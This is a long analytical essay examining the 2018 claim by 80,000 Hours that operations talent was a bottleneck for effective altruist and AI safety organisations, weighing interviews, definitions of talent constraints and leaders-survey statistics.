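# The claim that operations talent was a bottleneck for effective altruist and AI safety organisations

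## What did the claim say, and what would make it true?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Its members have founded charities, research institutes and grantmaking bodies, several of which work on AI safety, the attempt to reduce the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. These organisations need people to pay salaries, hire staff, handle legal matters, run offices and organise events, which effective altruists call operations. Between 2017 and 2019, many effective altruists came to believe that a shortage of people who could do this work well was holding their organisations back.

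The best-known statement of that belief is "Why operations management is one of the biggest bottlenecks in effective altruism", which Benjamin Todd and Roman Duda of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, published in March 2018. The charity has since edited and renamed the article, but a reference on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, preserves the original title. Todd and Duda argued that leaders of effective altruist organisations, including AI safety groups, could not find enough skilled operations staff. They thought someone with a gift for the work might do more good in such a job than by earning a high salary and giving much of it away. They drew on 12 people who had done the work and on a survey of leaders from the year before. The charity's write-up of that survey, *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), had already reported that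 many organisations could not hire as many good operations candidates as they wanted.

### The employers and the work

Most of the employers were tiny. 80,000 Hours, which researches careers and advises people one to one, ran on 6.3 person-years of core staff time and about $767,000 in 2017, according to its *Annual review December 2017* (2017). It shared a legal entity with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports local groups and runs the movement's main conferences. CEA grew from 17 staff to 21 that year, according to *CEA’s 2017 review and 2018 plans* (2017).

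The two research organisations were not much bigger. Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University in 2005 to study big-picture questions about the human future. It closed in 2024 (Sandberg, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, 2024). Open Philanthropy (2017) put FHI's yearly income and spending at around £1 million each. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, does mathematical and computer science research on making smarter-than-human AI safe. MIRI (2017) told donors it expected to spend roughly $1.9 million that year, and a later MIRI head count implies that it had about 11 researchers at the end of 2017.

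Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, operated on a much larger scale than the other four organisations, all of which it funded. In 2017 it recommended well over $100 million in grants for causes from farm animal welfare to AI. So the employers who said they lacked staff had a wealthy funder and were growing. MIRI planned to hire around ten researchers in two years. FHI had just secured 50% more office space and was drawing up plans to streamline its operations team, according to the Future of Humanity Institute's *Q2 2017 FHI Quarterly Update* (2017).

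Paying people is the clearest example of operations work. Someone has to draw up budgets, track expenses, set up a payment system, and find a bookkeeper, an accountant for advice and an auditor. In the 2018 article, now 80,000 Hours' *Operations management*, Todd and Duda stressed that such a system has to work almost 100% of the time, because everyone must be paid on time and the organisation must obey local law.

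Running a conference is a different sort of operations job. The organiser invites speakers, finds a venue, decides whom to admit and arranges a programme, then has to coordinate many things at once on the day without a mistake. CEA ran three conferences in 2017, for more than 1,600 attendees in total. Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI told 80,000 Hours that the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico, which helped to launch the AI safety field, was probably more important than any single piece of recent research, and that most of the effort behind it took operational skill. This is the opinion of one manager who hired for such roles, but it does explain why people in the movement did not regard operations as routine support work.

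In *How the audacity to fix things without asking permission* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Tara Mac Aulay, who ran operations at CEA before becoming its chief executive, said that creativity and initiative matter more in operations than being organised. In an earlier hospital job, she had found that pharmacists were spending 30% of their time on one-off drug requests. She used the dispensing records to identify which drugs kept running out, and calculated that her work saved the hospital $8 million. If employers want creativity and initiative in operations hires, they can be short of good candidates even when many organised people apply.

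### Talent-constrained, funding-constrained, bottleneck

The term "talent gap" is older than the claim about operations. 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (November 2015) complained that effective altruists thought too much about where money was short and too little about where people were. A cause is funding-constrained if extra money buys a lot of progress, and talent-constrained, or has a "talent gap", if the hard part is finding people with a particular set of skills. A cause can be both. The article's AI safety example was about researchers.

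80,000 Hours also offered a more precise test. A cause is constrained by a type of talent if adding a paid worker with that talent would create much more progress than adding funding equal to the worker's salary. Suppose, with invented figures, that an office manager on $60,000 a year brings as much progress as $300,000 of donations would. That is five times what donating her salary would bring, so the cause is constrained by her type of talent. If she brings only as much progress as another $60,000 would, the cause is not constrained in this way, even if its staff are busy.

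80,000 Hours did not specify how much counts as "much". It granted that employers can always convert money into staff at some rate, by paying unusually high salaries or waiting years while people train, so a talent constraint means that this conversion is slow and expensive. The charity suggested gauging the constraint by asking leaders how they would trade donations against hires, and later asked them this in surveys.

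The EA Forum's *Talent vs. funding constraints* illustrates the contrast with two imaginary employers that each have ten staff and want to grow. One has $5 million a year and has been hiring for a year without finding anyone suitable. The other has under $1 million, which barely covers its costs, and has had to pass over several able people who wrote in asking for work. The example relies on an unfilled job, whereas the 2015 test depends on what the missing worker would have added, which could be little even if the job stays empty for a year.

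*Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (80,000 Hours, 2018) gives a rival definition. Under it, an organisation is talent-constrained when a person who could take a reasonably important job there would typically help it more by taking the job than by "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job elsewhere and donating. This definition compares the worker's value in the job with their possible donations instead of their salary, which is a problem for operations in particular. Someone who could never earn much has little to donate, so almost any useful job passes the test. 80,000 Hours acknowledged this flaw in a footnote, using the example of a community organiser whose skills would earn little in the private sector.

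"Bottleneck" is the strongest of these terms. 80,000 Hours defined it as the resource a field most needs to make progress. More exactly, a bottleneck, or binding constraint, is the input whose scarcity limits output, so a little more of it helps more than a comparable amount of anything else. The other candidates here include money, management time, new ideas and coordination.

### What 80,000 Hours took back

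80,000 Hours published its clarification, a list of nine misconceptions, on its site on 12 November 2018, eight months after the operations article. People often date the correction to April 2019, because in that month 80,000 Hours added notes to the top of its older pages saying that its use of "talent gaps" had caused confusion and that the pages may mislead anyone who does not also read the clarification. *Thoughts on 80,000 Hours’ research that might help with job-search frustrations* (Koehler, 2019) recounts that early in 2019 a forum post drew attention to how hard it was to get a job at an effective altruist organisation and how frustrated many applicants felt.

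80,000 Hours withdrew the general phrase because, it said, fields are rarely short of "talent" as such. It said the phrase wrongly suggested that any able person could help and that those who failed to get jobs had no talent. It also rejected readers' inferences that a skill shortage makes a job easy to get, and that an organisation that puts a huge value on its recent hires must have hiring as its top priority.

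80,000 Hours still claimed that particular skills were scarce, and still included operations among them. It wrote that work on AI was highly constrained by a shortage of people who were skilled in operations, especially those able to run academic institutes or nonprofits with fewer than 50 staff, and who also understood the long-term issues around AI. That is much narrower than "operations management". In the same document, 80,000 Hours acknowledged that some positions that would have been hard to fill a couple of years earlier now drew so many good applicants that employers could not tell the top ones apart, but it did not name the positions.

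Narrowing the claim made it more accurate but harder to test. 80,000 Hours reasoned that a narrowly defined role is harder to fill and is therefore a bigger bottleneck. That does not follow, because an employer can make any post harder to fill by adding requirements, without making the post more valuable. *The career and the community*, an outside commentary from March 2019, warned that the new wording could mislead people. It argued that the charity's headline phrases had an outsized effect on readers, and that people who heard of a "skill gap" might build up skills and neglect networks and credentials. Todd kept to the narrower wording in 2020, when he said in 80,000 Hours' *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* that it was better to think about which types of people were in short supply than about talent in general.

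### Three things the claim could mean

The weakest version of the claim is that leaders want more operations staff. They plainly did in 2017, but people can want something without being willing to give anything up for it, and leaders of growing organisations want more of most things.

A stronger version is that employers cannot fill their operations vacancies at the pay they offer. This is a shortage in the everyday sense, but there may still be plenty of able people if the pay is too low or the job description too restrictive.

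The strongest version of the claim is that one more good operations hire would raise output more than any other use of the same effort. Only this version describes a binding constraint. The effort includes the months that managers spend on recruiting and training, so a leader can value the last hire highly and still be right not to look for another. The claim is also about the value of adding one more person. An institute with nobody to run its payroll will soon stop functioning, but a second payroll manager might not help.

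"One of the biggest bottlenecks" is looser than this, and 80,000 Hours did say that constraints come in degrees. On a fair reading, the 2018 title means that an operations hire would be among the most useful additions, though not necessarily the most useful. That is still a comparison with other additions, so a count of vacancies cannot establish it.

| Version of the claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
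|---|---|---|
| Leaders want more operations staff | Survey answers, hiring plans, advertised posts | Leaders put other hires well ahead; posts disappear from plans |
| Employers cannot fill vacancies at the pay offered | Posts open for many months, failed searches, rising pay, lowered standards | Quick hires, several good candidates for each post |
| One more good hire beats any other use of the effort | Work left undone, researchers doing administration, projects delayed for lack of staff, output that jumps after a hire | New hires change little; ideas, management or money hold up the work |

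Some of these signs are weaker evidence than they look. Pay, for example, can rise just because a funder has become generous. Lowered standards are better evidence, as when an employer that had insisted on mission alignment (sharing its goals and ways of thinking) starts hiring people without it. Work left undone is the sign closest to the strongest version of the claim, but it is also the easiest to assert without evidence.

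Open Philanthropy is a useful test case. Its plans for 2017 included hiring a director of operations, but when it reviewed that year, an interim director held the post and it still felt "capacity-constrained on the operations front". The permanent director, Beth Jones, joined in May 2018, according to Open Philanthropy's *Our Progress in 2018 and Plans for 2019*. The delay is equally consistent with a shortage of candidates at the pay offered and with a slow, choosy search. Open Philanthropy also hired two grants associates in 2017, and its grant logistics team halved the average time between a recommendation and the money reaching the grantee. That looks like a real gain in output from operations work, though better procedures may explain some of it, and these facts don't show whether another grant investigator would have added more.

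### Timeline, 2016 to 2026

- 2016: 80,000 Hours ran the first of four yearly surveys of leaders at effective altruist organisations.
- August 2017: Leaders answered the second survey, mostly at a gathering in Oakland. 80,000 Hours published the results in November.
- March 2018: Todd and Duda published the operations article.
- June and July 2018: 80,000 Hours released podcast interviews with Mac Aulay and then with Tanya Singh of FHI. 80,000 Hours' *Topic archive* lists the second as "ending the operations management bottleneck in effective altruism". In June CEA was advertising four posts in operations, events and project management, equal to about a fifth of its staff at the end of 2017.
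- November 2018: 80,000 Hours published its clarification of "talent gaps", and in April 2019 it added the warning notes to older pages.
- 2020: 80,000 Hours softened the operations claim.
- January 2021: Eli_Nathan (2021), in *Some Scattered Thoughts on Operations*, observed after a year in the field that discussion of operations careers had died down.
- 2021 to 2022: Funding grew quickly, and 80,000 Hours added to its article that organisations therefore needed more operations people.
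- September 2023: 80,000 Hours published a guide to "organisation-building" as a skill and filed it under operations.
- February 2026: Nick (2026), in *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, asked why, if causes needed people so badly, each new role on the charity's job board seemed to attract hundreds of applicants. The question covered jobs of every kind.
- April 2026: 80,000 Hours filed another career review under operations.

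## Why did career advisers think operations staff were scarce?

Todd and Duda argued in a 2018 article that operations staff were scarce because fast-growing organisations needed much more operations work than before, and few people in effective altruism were both able and willing to do it. Their argument depends on both claims, since a shortage exists only when demand exceeds supply.

80,000 Hours has edited the article since 2018 without marking every change, so some sentences may have been added later, but the charity's two podcast interviews from the summer of 2018 cover most of the same premises. The charity has also changed the summary in a way that matters for the argument. Todd and Duda originally wrote that operations was "right now" one of the most valuable jobs that anyone in effective altruism, or anyone working on existential risk, could take. (An existential risk is one that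 could destroy humanity or its long-term prospects.) The charity has since dropped "right now" and suggests that operations could be the best role for a reader who is a good fit.

### Rising demand

80,000 Hours argued that people who could start straight away were very useful, because funding had suddenly increased over the previous few years while hiring was still slow and risky and a good team took years to build. That may well be true, but it applies equally to researchers and managers, so it does not show that operations in particular was a bottleneck.

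Todd and Duda had two further reasons that applied specifically to operations. First, a handful of colleagues can get by without formal systems, but they thought operations becomes dramatically more important as a team grows from five people to more than 30. Second, extra money makes the time of senior managers and grantmakers more valuable, which makes the work of an assistant who saves them time more valuable too.

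To take invented figures, suppose each researcher loses a fifth of the week to administration. A team of five then loses the equivalent of one full-time post, and a team of 30 loses six. If a new hire takes over all the small team's administration but works no faster than the researchers did, the team gets back one researcher's time for one salary, which is not enough to make the hire a "multiplier", as the article calls operations staff. The hire adds more by working faster, by freeing someone whose time is worth more or, best of all, by building a system that everyone uses. An expenses system takes roughly as long to build for five people as for 30, so if it halves the lost time, it saves the small team the equivalent of half a post and the large team three.

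The work of communicating also grows faster than the head count. Five people form 10 pairs who might need to keep each other informed, and 30 people form 435. In the interview *Tanya Singh on ending the operations management bottleneck in effective altruism* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Singh, then executive assistant to Nick Bostrom at FHI, said she thought a group of like-minded friends could no longer all talk to each other directly once it reached around 10 to 15 people. Past that size, she said, someone has to make sure people don't make decisions based on partial information.

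Measurements of how much research time operations staff save are hard to find. 80,000 Hours reported that MIRI's researchers spent more than 95% of their working time on research, thanks to its operations team, but didn't estimate what the figure would have been without one. Singh joined an FHI operations team of five, and within about four months the others had moved to different roles. For five or six months she was almost the only operations person in an institute of about 20. She told Wiblin and Harris that she could free more than eight hours of researchers' time in a day. She had earlier estimated that she saved Bostrom alone an hour a day, a figure she called "handwavy". She also remembered wasting two hours of a researcher's time while failing to install a printer. Comparing FHI's output in those months with its output under a full team would give much stronger evidence than her estimates.

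Mac Aulay thought the time-saving argument missed most of the point. Robert Wiblin, who hosted both interviews, asked her in June 2018 where the article had gone wrong. She told him and Harris that operations shouldn't be treated as a fixed ratio, such as one operations person for every three researchers, because a good operations person makes new kinds of project possible. She gave the example of CEA's grants programme, where a mostly automated system for tracking and scoring let CEA review about 700 applications. Without it, she thought, CEA might have looked at only 30 or so, from people it already knew.

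If Mac Aulay is right, operations staff are worth more than a calculation of lost hours suggests, but it is also harder to estimate how many an organisation needs from its size. Singh said she did not know the right number. She thought having too many operations staff could be as harmful as having too few, though she and Wiblin agreed that no effective altruist organisation had too many yet.

Wiblin suggested that operations staff also prevent disasters. At one unnamed organisation, they had caught someone embezzling money that it needed to survive. This is a good reason to have a competent finance person, but it is little evidence of how valuable a second or third would be.

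### Short supply

80,000 Hours' first explanation for the short supply was that effective altruism seemed more likely to attract researchers, philosophers and software engineers than people who were good at operations. Yet Todd and Duda also told readers that they needed no background in operations, that a smart and hardworking person with the right mindset could usually learn the specifics fairly quickly, and that promising candidates often ruled themselves out. If so, the movement already contained plenty of potential operations staff who had never considered the job. Several people already doing it were good at research by ordinary standards. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who ran the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, had a PhD, and Andrew Snyder-Beattie of FHI was working on one.

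Todd and Duda could reply that competent people are common but excellent ones are rare, and they did say there was a big difference between the two. Singh's experience only modestly supports this. When Wiblin asked whether the best applicant for an operations post was usually much better than the second best, she told Wiblin and Harris that it wasn't, in her experience, though some applicants did stand out. She had mostly hired project managers at Snapdeal, an Indian online retailer, which may not tell us much about hiring at a research institute.

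Advisers also thought operations staff got little recognition, because colleagues take the work for granted when it goes well and are annoyed when it goes wrong. Mac Aulay had expected low status too, but she told Wiblin and Harris that colleagues at CEA constantly gave her positive feedback because she made their jobs easier. She rose to run the organisation, so an office manager's experience might be less happy. She also complained that the article left out how enjoyable the work is, with its variety, autonomy and quick feedback on whether a plan worked. Perhaps some people who would have liked the job were put off because advisers presented it mainly as a way to free up other people's time.

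Todd and Duda next argued that people with the skill do not realise it is rare. Malo Bourgon of MIRI said that basically everyone he knew who was good at operations could not see why others thought it special. Caitlin Elizondo of CEA suggested to 80,000 Hours that this is because children are compared on their schoolwork and hardly ever on their ability to organise things. Mac Aulay described a trial in which she asked two candidates to collect a package from a depot. One took three days, after finding the depot closed and then returning without the right identification. The other phoned ahead and finished in an hour.

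This premise is hard to test. Someone who says the job is easy may be gifted and modest, or the job may really be easy. And if the main problem is that people do not know they are good at operations, telling them is an easy remedy, so the shortage should not last long. Singh did expect it to be temporary, but for a different reason. The organisations were so new that someone with 25 years in industry would see little to gain from joining, and for the time being they attracted young people who were unsure what they wanted to do.

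The strain the work can put on staff is another possible reason for scarcity, though Todd and Duda said less about it. A missed payroll or a botched conference is hard to fix afterwards, and problems can arise outside office hours. Singh told Wiblin and Harris that her job at FHI was the hardest she had ever had. While she was on her own there, she felt at fault for everything that didn't get done, although her colleagues were kind about it. She attributed her very long hours to her temperament and did not think the job required them.

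Wiblin had seen operations staff get overwhelmed, and thought this was partly because there were too few of them. Understaffing could also worsen the shortage, since it makes the job worse and drives people away. Mac Aulay was more relaxed about the pressure. She told Wiblin and Harris that there was always something urgent and worthwhile to do, and that an operations person swamped with routine tasks should find a way to automate them. But she also advised people who find many competing demands stressful to do something else.

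### Why not hire outsiders?

The arguments so far concern only people inside the movement. There are huge numbers of office managers, accountants and event organisers outside it, so the case for scarcity also depends heavily on the premise that most of them would be unsuitable.

80,000 Hours thought it valuable for almost all operations staff to have a good "fit" with effective altruism. By this it meant sharing the movement's values, caring a lot about social impact, knowing the topics that effective altruists discuss and having connections among them. Requiring all this can greatly reduce the number of candidates. Suppose that 1,000 people in a city could do a job well and would accept the pay. If 2% of them fit the description, the employer has 20 candidates. If half of those would rather do research, it has 10, and other organisations may want to hire the same 10.

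Some of Todd and Duda's reasons for the requirement are about doing the job well. An operations manager might have to decide how much legal risk to take over a visa, or whether to pay for a professional accountant. Someone who has absorbed the organisation's values can make these decisions alone. Carrick Flynn, who had worked in operations at FHI, said that colleagues cannot rely on the judgement of someone with different priorities unless everyone spends a lot more time communicating. An academic project manager also has to understand the research well enough to write grant applications.

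The article also reports that 80,000 Hours had found that people who were less interested in effective altruism were much more likely to leave. 80,000 Hours also wanted organisations to hire people they could promote or move into other roles. These are reasonable grounds for an employer to prefer an insider, but they do not show that an outsider would do the advertised job badly.

Todd and Duda wrote that fit is not essential and that other strengths can make up for a lack of it. Outsiders can sometimes provide accounting and legal advice, or do work that has clear steps, a standard job title and results that are easy to check. They can also sometimes fill remote or temporary posts, which have less effect on an organisation's culture. Larger and more established organisations can absorb people with different values more easily. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, regularly hired people who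 were less motivated by effective altruism.

Two details don't fit well with the rest of the argument. Todd and Duda had seen several organisations struggle to find a good bookkeeper, although bookkeeping seems to meet their conditions for hiring an outsider. A lack of aligned candidates therefore cannot be the whole explanation, and low pay, jobs too small to interest a professional or clumsy recruiting may have contributed. Also, according to the article, demand rises as organisations grow, but larger organisations can more easily hire from outside, so some of the growth that caused the shortage should also have eased it.

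Mac Aulay strongly favoured hiring insiders. At CEA she had recruited people committed to the community, because she thought operations staff could not set priorities well without knowing the community. She told Wiblin and Harris that people from more traditional backgrounds tended to focus too much on professionalism or full legal compliance, whereas CEA preferred to ask what would happen if it did not meet every requirement. A charity's trustees might well see that caution among outsiders as an advantage.

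Her better evidence was CEA's attempt to outsource financial work to a prominent professional services firm, which she called "horrendous". CEA took the work back and learned a lot about accounting. It then outsourced much of the bookkeeping again, using a system it had designed with qualified accountants. The second attempt seems to have gone better, which suggests that the first went badly partly because CEA had not known what to ask for.

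In her talk *Force Multiplication*, Singh (2018) called value alignment extremely important for operations staff, because people who believe in the mission do not question their life choices at every setback. But in July she told Wiblin and Harris that only senior roles had to go to aligned people. Other roles could go to someone who liked a pleasant office and a finished to-do list, as long as they had some appreciation of what the organisation was trying to do.

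Wiblin then asked her for the best argument that operations staff need no interest in the cause. She answered that the skills are easy to identify, so a project manager with strong references who has succeeded in another industry could well succeed again. She was also more hopeful than Mac Aulay about outsourcing, and thought organisations could hand over up to 80% of their financial and personnel management as the field matured. They were already sharing some services through the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a nonprofit that took on tasks such as visas and contractors for other groups.

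Singh's version seems more plausible than a rule for almost all operations staff. 80,000 Hours noted that some of its interviewees put less weight on fit than it did, although all of them thought fit was useful. If Singh is right, the shortage was mostly of senior people. *Scaling organisations making AI go well*, a more recent 80,000 Hours career review, makes a similar but narrower claim that few senior candidates combine the right experience with enough knowledge of AI safety to inform strategy.

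### Twelve interviews

Apart from the 2017 survey of leaders, the article's main evidence was what 12 people, all named, told 80,000 Hours. They had worked at CEA, MIRI, FHI, CSER, BERI and Open Philanthropy, often in leadership positions. Eight of them had worked at a group concerned with AI or other existential risks, so the article has more evidence about AI safety organisations than its general title suggests. Three of the 12 were from CEA, which shared a legal entity with 80,000 Hours.

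The 12 insiders on Todd and Duda's list know what the work involves, what makes a good colleague, and what goes wrong when a post is empty, so the skills and working methods in the article are probably its most reliable part. But their views cannot show how many able people were looking for such jobs, or whether operations staff were scarcer than researchers or managers. The list includes nobody who had applied and been turned down, and nobody from the private sector who could explain why they had not applied. Most of the 12 had benefited from working in operations, and several were recruiting. Amy Willey Labenz, who had worked at both MIRI and CEA, mentioned that she was organising an event to bring in more operations people. They may still have been right, but people in their position would probably think the work was undervalued even if there were no shortage.

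One interviewee's later career is slight evidence against the claim. By June 2018, Mac Aulay had left CEA to earn to give as an entrepreneur, an option the article had rated below operations work. She might have had many reasons for the move, and she still recommended operations to others.

The AI safety cases are better evidence that operations work is valuable than that operations staff were scarce. Todd and Duda drew on a talk by Snyder-Beattie and Bourgon about operations roles in AI safety. 80,000 Hours quotes Bourgon complaining that people who could not do policy or technical work assumed operations was second-tier and easy to fill, when FHI and MIRI needed their help. Snyder-Beattie's favourite example was the Puerto Rico conference, which took place in 2015, according to Metacast's *The Scouts* (2025). By 2018 it was a past case of people with operational skill getting something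 important done, and it does not show that a later event failed for lack of them.

Todd and Duda used several careers to show how far operations could take people. Kyle Scott went from personal assistant at FHI to manager at BERI. Ó hÉigeartaigh was a project manager at FHI before he led CSER. Flynn joined FHI as an office manager on a three-week contract, and about two years later he was assistant director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. These examples would appeal to applicants, but each move also left an operations post to fill. Scott belonged to the FHI team that had dispersed around Singh. Part of the shortage at FHI therefore came from operations staff leaving for other work, and new recruits would not have fixed it for long if they too had moved on after a year.

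Singh gave the closest thing to direct evidence of scarcity. She said in her talk that operations roles tended to stay open for a really long time, until an academic took on the work or someone finally found an operations person. When researchers do administration because a post is empty, that is one of the better signs of a real constraint, although she did not say how often this happened. She also told Wiblin and Harris that FHI had often run a recruitment round and hired nobody, but did not specify which kinds of job. She advised managers who were very unsure about a candidate that it was probably better not to hire. Under a rule like that, some of FHI's posts could have stayed empty even when competent people applied.

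## What did surveys of organisation leaders measure?

The 2017 survey of leaders that Todd and Duda relied on was the second of four. 80,000 Hours ran the first three itself and compiled the fourth with CEA. From 2017 onwards, most respondents had been invited to the EA Leaders Forum, a private annual meeting of senior staff from across the movement.

For the first survey, in August 2016, 80,000 Hours asked 16 organisations which of six roles they were looking to fill. According to 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations short of?* (2017), ten wanted generalist researchers, seven wanted web developers, seven wanted managers, six wanted operations staff, five wanted administrators and five wanted marketing staff.

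In 2017 the charity began surveying individuals instead of organisations, and asking about skills instead of open jobs. Each person chose skills once for their own organisation and once for the movement as a whole.

| Survey | Who answered | What they chose | Result for operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | 16 organisations | Roles they were looking to hire for, from six options | 6 of 16, fourth place |
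| August 2017 | 38 people, 86% of those asked | Skills their organisation needed to attract, and skills they wanted more of in the movement | 10 for own organisation, 13 for the movement; joint fifth of 19 on the combined count |
| Mostly June 2018 | 37 people, about two-thirds of those asked | Up to six types of talent needed over the next five years, for own organisation and for the movement | 20 and 21; first of 23 on the combined count |
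| Around July 2019 | 33 people, 59% of those asked | Same question as in 2018 | Sixth place; 16 fewer mentions than in 2018 across the two questions |

The combined counts include both answers, so a leader who chose operations both times counts twice. The 41 mentions in 2018 came from at most 37 people.

After CEA scaled the 2018 figures to allow for the different sample, mentions of operations fell more than those of any other skill between 2018 and 2019. Operations made up about 9% of all the skills respondents chose for their own organisations in 2019, meaning roughly 16 of the 33 respondents chose it, compared with 20 of 37 in 2018. So most of the lost mentions came from the question about the movement.

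### What choosing operations meant

From 2018, respondents could choose up to six types of talent that they would need more of over the next five years. This question measured expected demand, so a leader who planned to triple her staff by 2023 could choose operations without having a vacancy. Her answer would count the same as that of a leader who had spent six months failing to hire an operations manager.

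Leaders also didn't have to weigh one need against another, except to stay within a limit of six. The 37 respondents in 80,000 Hours' *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018) made 183 choices for their own organisations, or about five each. Operations counted the same whether it was a leader's first concern or her fifth. A list of five additions that a leader would welcome can't show that any one of them was the binding constraint.

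The method also favours widespread needs over large ones. If 20 charities each expect to hire one operations manager, and two laboratories each expect to hire 15 machine learning researchers, operations gets 20 votes and machine learning gets only two, even though machine learning has 30 jobs to fill and operations has 20. Operations will tend to do well in this kind of count because every organisation has to pay people and obey the law.

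80,000 Hours suspected that skills such as web development got few votes mostly because the movement already had plenty of people with them, and it attributed philosophers' last place to a glut of philosophy graduates. If so, leaders were considering supply as well as demand, so their answers come closer to measuring a shortage. But nobody knows how much each leader took supply into account.

The leaders were also probably not looking five years ahead. Operations rose from the middle of the list to the top and then fell to sixth place in under two years, and a real five-year need shouldn't change that fast. Leaders may have named whatever was on their minds that summer, such as a failed search for an office manager or an article they had just read.

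It would have helped if the leaders surveys had also asked which roles were hardest to fill. Animal Advocacy Careers, which gives careers advice to people who want to help animals, included that question when it surveyed 12 chief executives and hiring staff at nine animal charities. One of its researchers described the results in the comments on *A naive analysis on if EA is talent constrained*. As in the leaders surveys, respondents could choose up to six skills that their organisation most needed. Five chose fundraising, which put it second only to management. But only two of the ten who answered the question about hard-to-fill roles named fundraising.

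The same researcher compared advertised jobs with existing ones at 27 animal charities. Fundraising mattered in 17% of the advertised jobs and 10% of the existing ones. This could mean that the advertised jobs were hard to fill or that the charities were expanding their fundraising. He called the comparison very weak evidence. Still, readers would have learned more about an operations shortage from either method than from a longer list of skills.

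### Constrained by talent in general

The charity also asked leaders to rate how far a lack of talent and a lack of money held their organisations back. The 2016 survey used a single scale from 1 (mainly talent-constrained) to 5 (mainly funding-constrained), and 80,000 Hours reported an average of 2.1. From 2017, leaders rated each constraint separately from 0 to 4. 80,000 Hours reported 2017 averages of 2.5 for talent and 1.2 for funding, although the 2018 write-up gives them as 2.6 and 1.1. In 2018 the averages were 2.8 and 1.5. CEA switched to scales from 1 to 5 in 2019 and found that the ratings had hardly changed.

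These figures are fairly good evidence that leaders felt the lack of people more than the lack of money, but they don't show which kinds of people were lacking. A research institute that could not find an economist and a conference organiser that could not find an events manager would both have rated talent as a serious constraint.

A question from 2017 has the same problem. 80,000 Hours asked leaders how much more good they would do over three years if their funding doubled, and how much more if the number of applicants doubled with no loss of quality. The 18 responses averaged 36% for funding and 48% for applicants. The question compares one resource with another, as a test for a bottleneck should, but it covers applicants of every kind. 80,000 Hours also did not break down by role the dollar values that leaders put on their recent hires.

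So the only survey evidence about operations in particular is the count of people who chose it from a list.

### How the article used the 2017 survey

Todd and Duda presented the 2017 survey as evidence that many leaders believed there was a shortage of skilled operations staff. Leaders had only said that they needed more such staff, which is a weaker claim. The article also makes the need look more prominent than it was in 80,000 Hours' full results. It lists operations third among the roles that leaders most often cited, but in the full results operations tied with machine learning expertise for fifth place, with 23 mentions each. The top choice, a catch-all for good calibration, wide knowledge and the ability to work out what is important, had 41.

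According to a footnote from 80,000 Hours, Todd and Duda ranked the skills by how many leaders chose each one for their own organisation. They left out answers that were not types of role, as well as broad skill sets such as government and policy expertise.

It is sensible to rank skills by what leaders wanted at their own organisations, because leaders know their own staff best and applicants join one employer rather than the whole movement. This moves operations from joint fifth to joint fourth. Leaving out the catch-all category for wide knowledge is also fair, because nobody advertises a job for that alone, and it moves operations up to joint third. Leaving out policy experts makes no difference to this ranking, since only six leaders wanted them at their own organisations.

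But three categories tied for third, with ten leaders choosing each: operations; administrators, assistants or office managers; and mathematicians, statisticians and other quantitative experts. The article's list includes the first two and omits the third, although a statistician seems as much a type of role as a generalist researcher. Nine leaders chose machine learning expertise, so one different answer could have changed the order.

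A better argument for the article's reading is that operations overlaps heavily with administration. Todd and Duda counted office management and executive assistance as operations work, so a leader who wanted an office manager could have ticked either option. Between 10 and 20 of the 38 respondents wanted someone to do this sort of work, depending on how many ticked both. If nobody did, the number was 20, as many as wanted generalist researchers. The charity could not publish individual answers because most respondents had asked for anonymity.

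The interviews and the survey were not fully independent, either. The organisations where the interviewees had worked, apart from BERI, supplied 14 of the 38 survey respondents, so interviewees who agreed with the survey were partly agreeing with their own colleagues.

### The rise in 2018

By June 2018 the number of leaders who wanted operations staff for their own organisation had doubled, from 10 of 38 to 20 of 37. A standard test of whether chance could produce such a rise divides the difference between the two shares by its standard error, which is roughly how far from zero the difference would typically be if nothing had really changed.

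The shares are 26.3% and 54.1%, a difference of 27.7 percentage points. Across both years, 30 of 75 people (40%) chose operations. The standard error is the square root of 0.4 × 0.6 × (1/38 + 1/37), which is about 11.3 points. Dividing 27.7 by 11.3 gives a z-score of about 2.45. If nothing had changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 1.4% of the time.

The calculation relies on several assumptions that don't hold. One is that everyone answered the question. 80,000 Hours noted that people with no affiliation could not answer questions about their own organisation, and five of the 2017 respondents were unaffiliated. Without them, the comparison is 10 of 33 against 20 of 37, and the z-score falls to 2.0. The 2018 survey also had five people listed under "Other". If they also skipped the question, the comparison is 10 of 33 against 20 of 32, and the z-score rises to 2.6.

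The calculation also treats the two groups as different people, though many of the same leaders probably answered in both years. When the same people answer twice, the z-score depends on how many changed their answer in each direction. Suppose 37 people answered both times. If 10 added operations to their list and nobody dropped it, the z-score would be 3.2. If 20 added it and 10 dropped it, the net change would be the same, but the z-score would be 1.8.

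A change this large was also more likely to appear somewhere because the surveys covered many skills. The 2017 and 2018 lists had 18 in common, and if each had a 1.4% chance of moving this much by luck, the chance that at least one would is a little over one in five. Correcting for this may be too strict, because anyone who had read the operations article would have looked at operations first. On the question about the movement, operations went from 13 to 21, which gives a lower z-score of about 1.96.

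Operations rose a great deal between 2017 and 2018, and it seems likely that leaders' answers really had changed. It is less clear that operations would have come first if the list of options had stayed the same. The catch-all option led in 2017 with 41 mentions, the same number operations got in 2018. The 2018 list dropped that option but had three narrower ones that seem to cover much the same ground: the hustle to set the right priorities, skill at forecasting and broad general knowledge. Together these got 46 mentions, but the highest of the three got only 25.

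A change of label explains little of the rise in votes for "operations". If leaders had just switched from "administrators" to "operations", administrators should have lost about as many votes as operations gained. At leaders' own organisations, administrators fell only from ten votes to eight.

### Why the 2018 survey does not confirm the article

80,000 Hours wrote that the high demand for operations talent in the 2018 survey was "consistent with" its article on the operations bottleneck. But the article could have influenced the answers, because it came out in March 2018 and most people answered the survey in June. The respondents were senior people in a small movement, in which 80,000 Hours was the best-known source of careers advice. Three of them worked for 80,000 Hours, and many of the others had probably read the article or heard about it.

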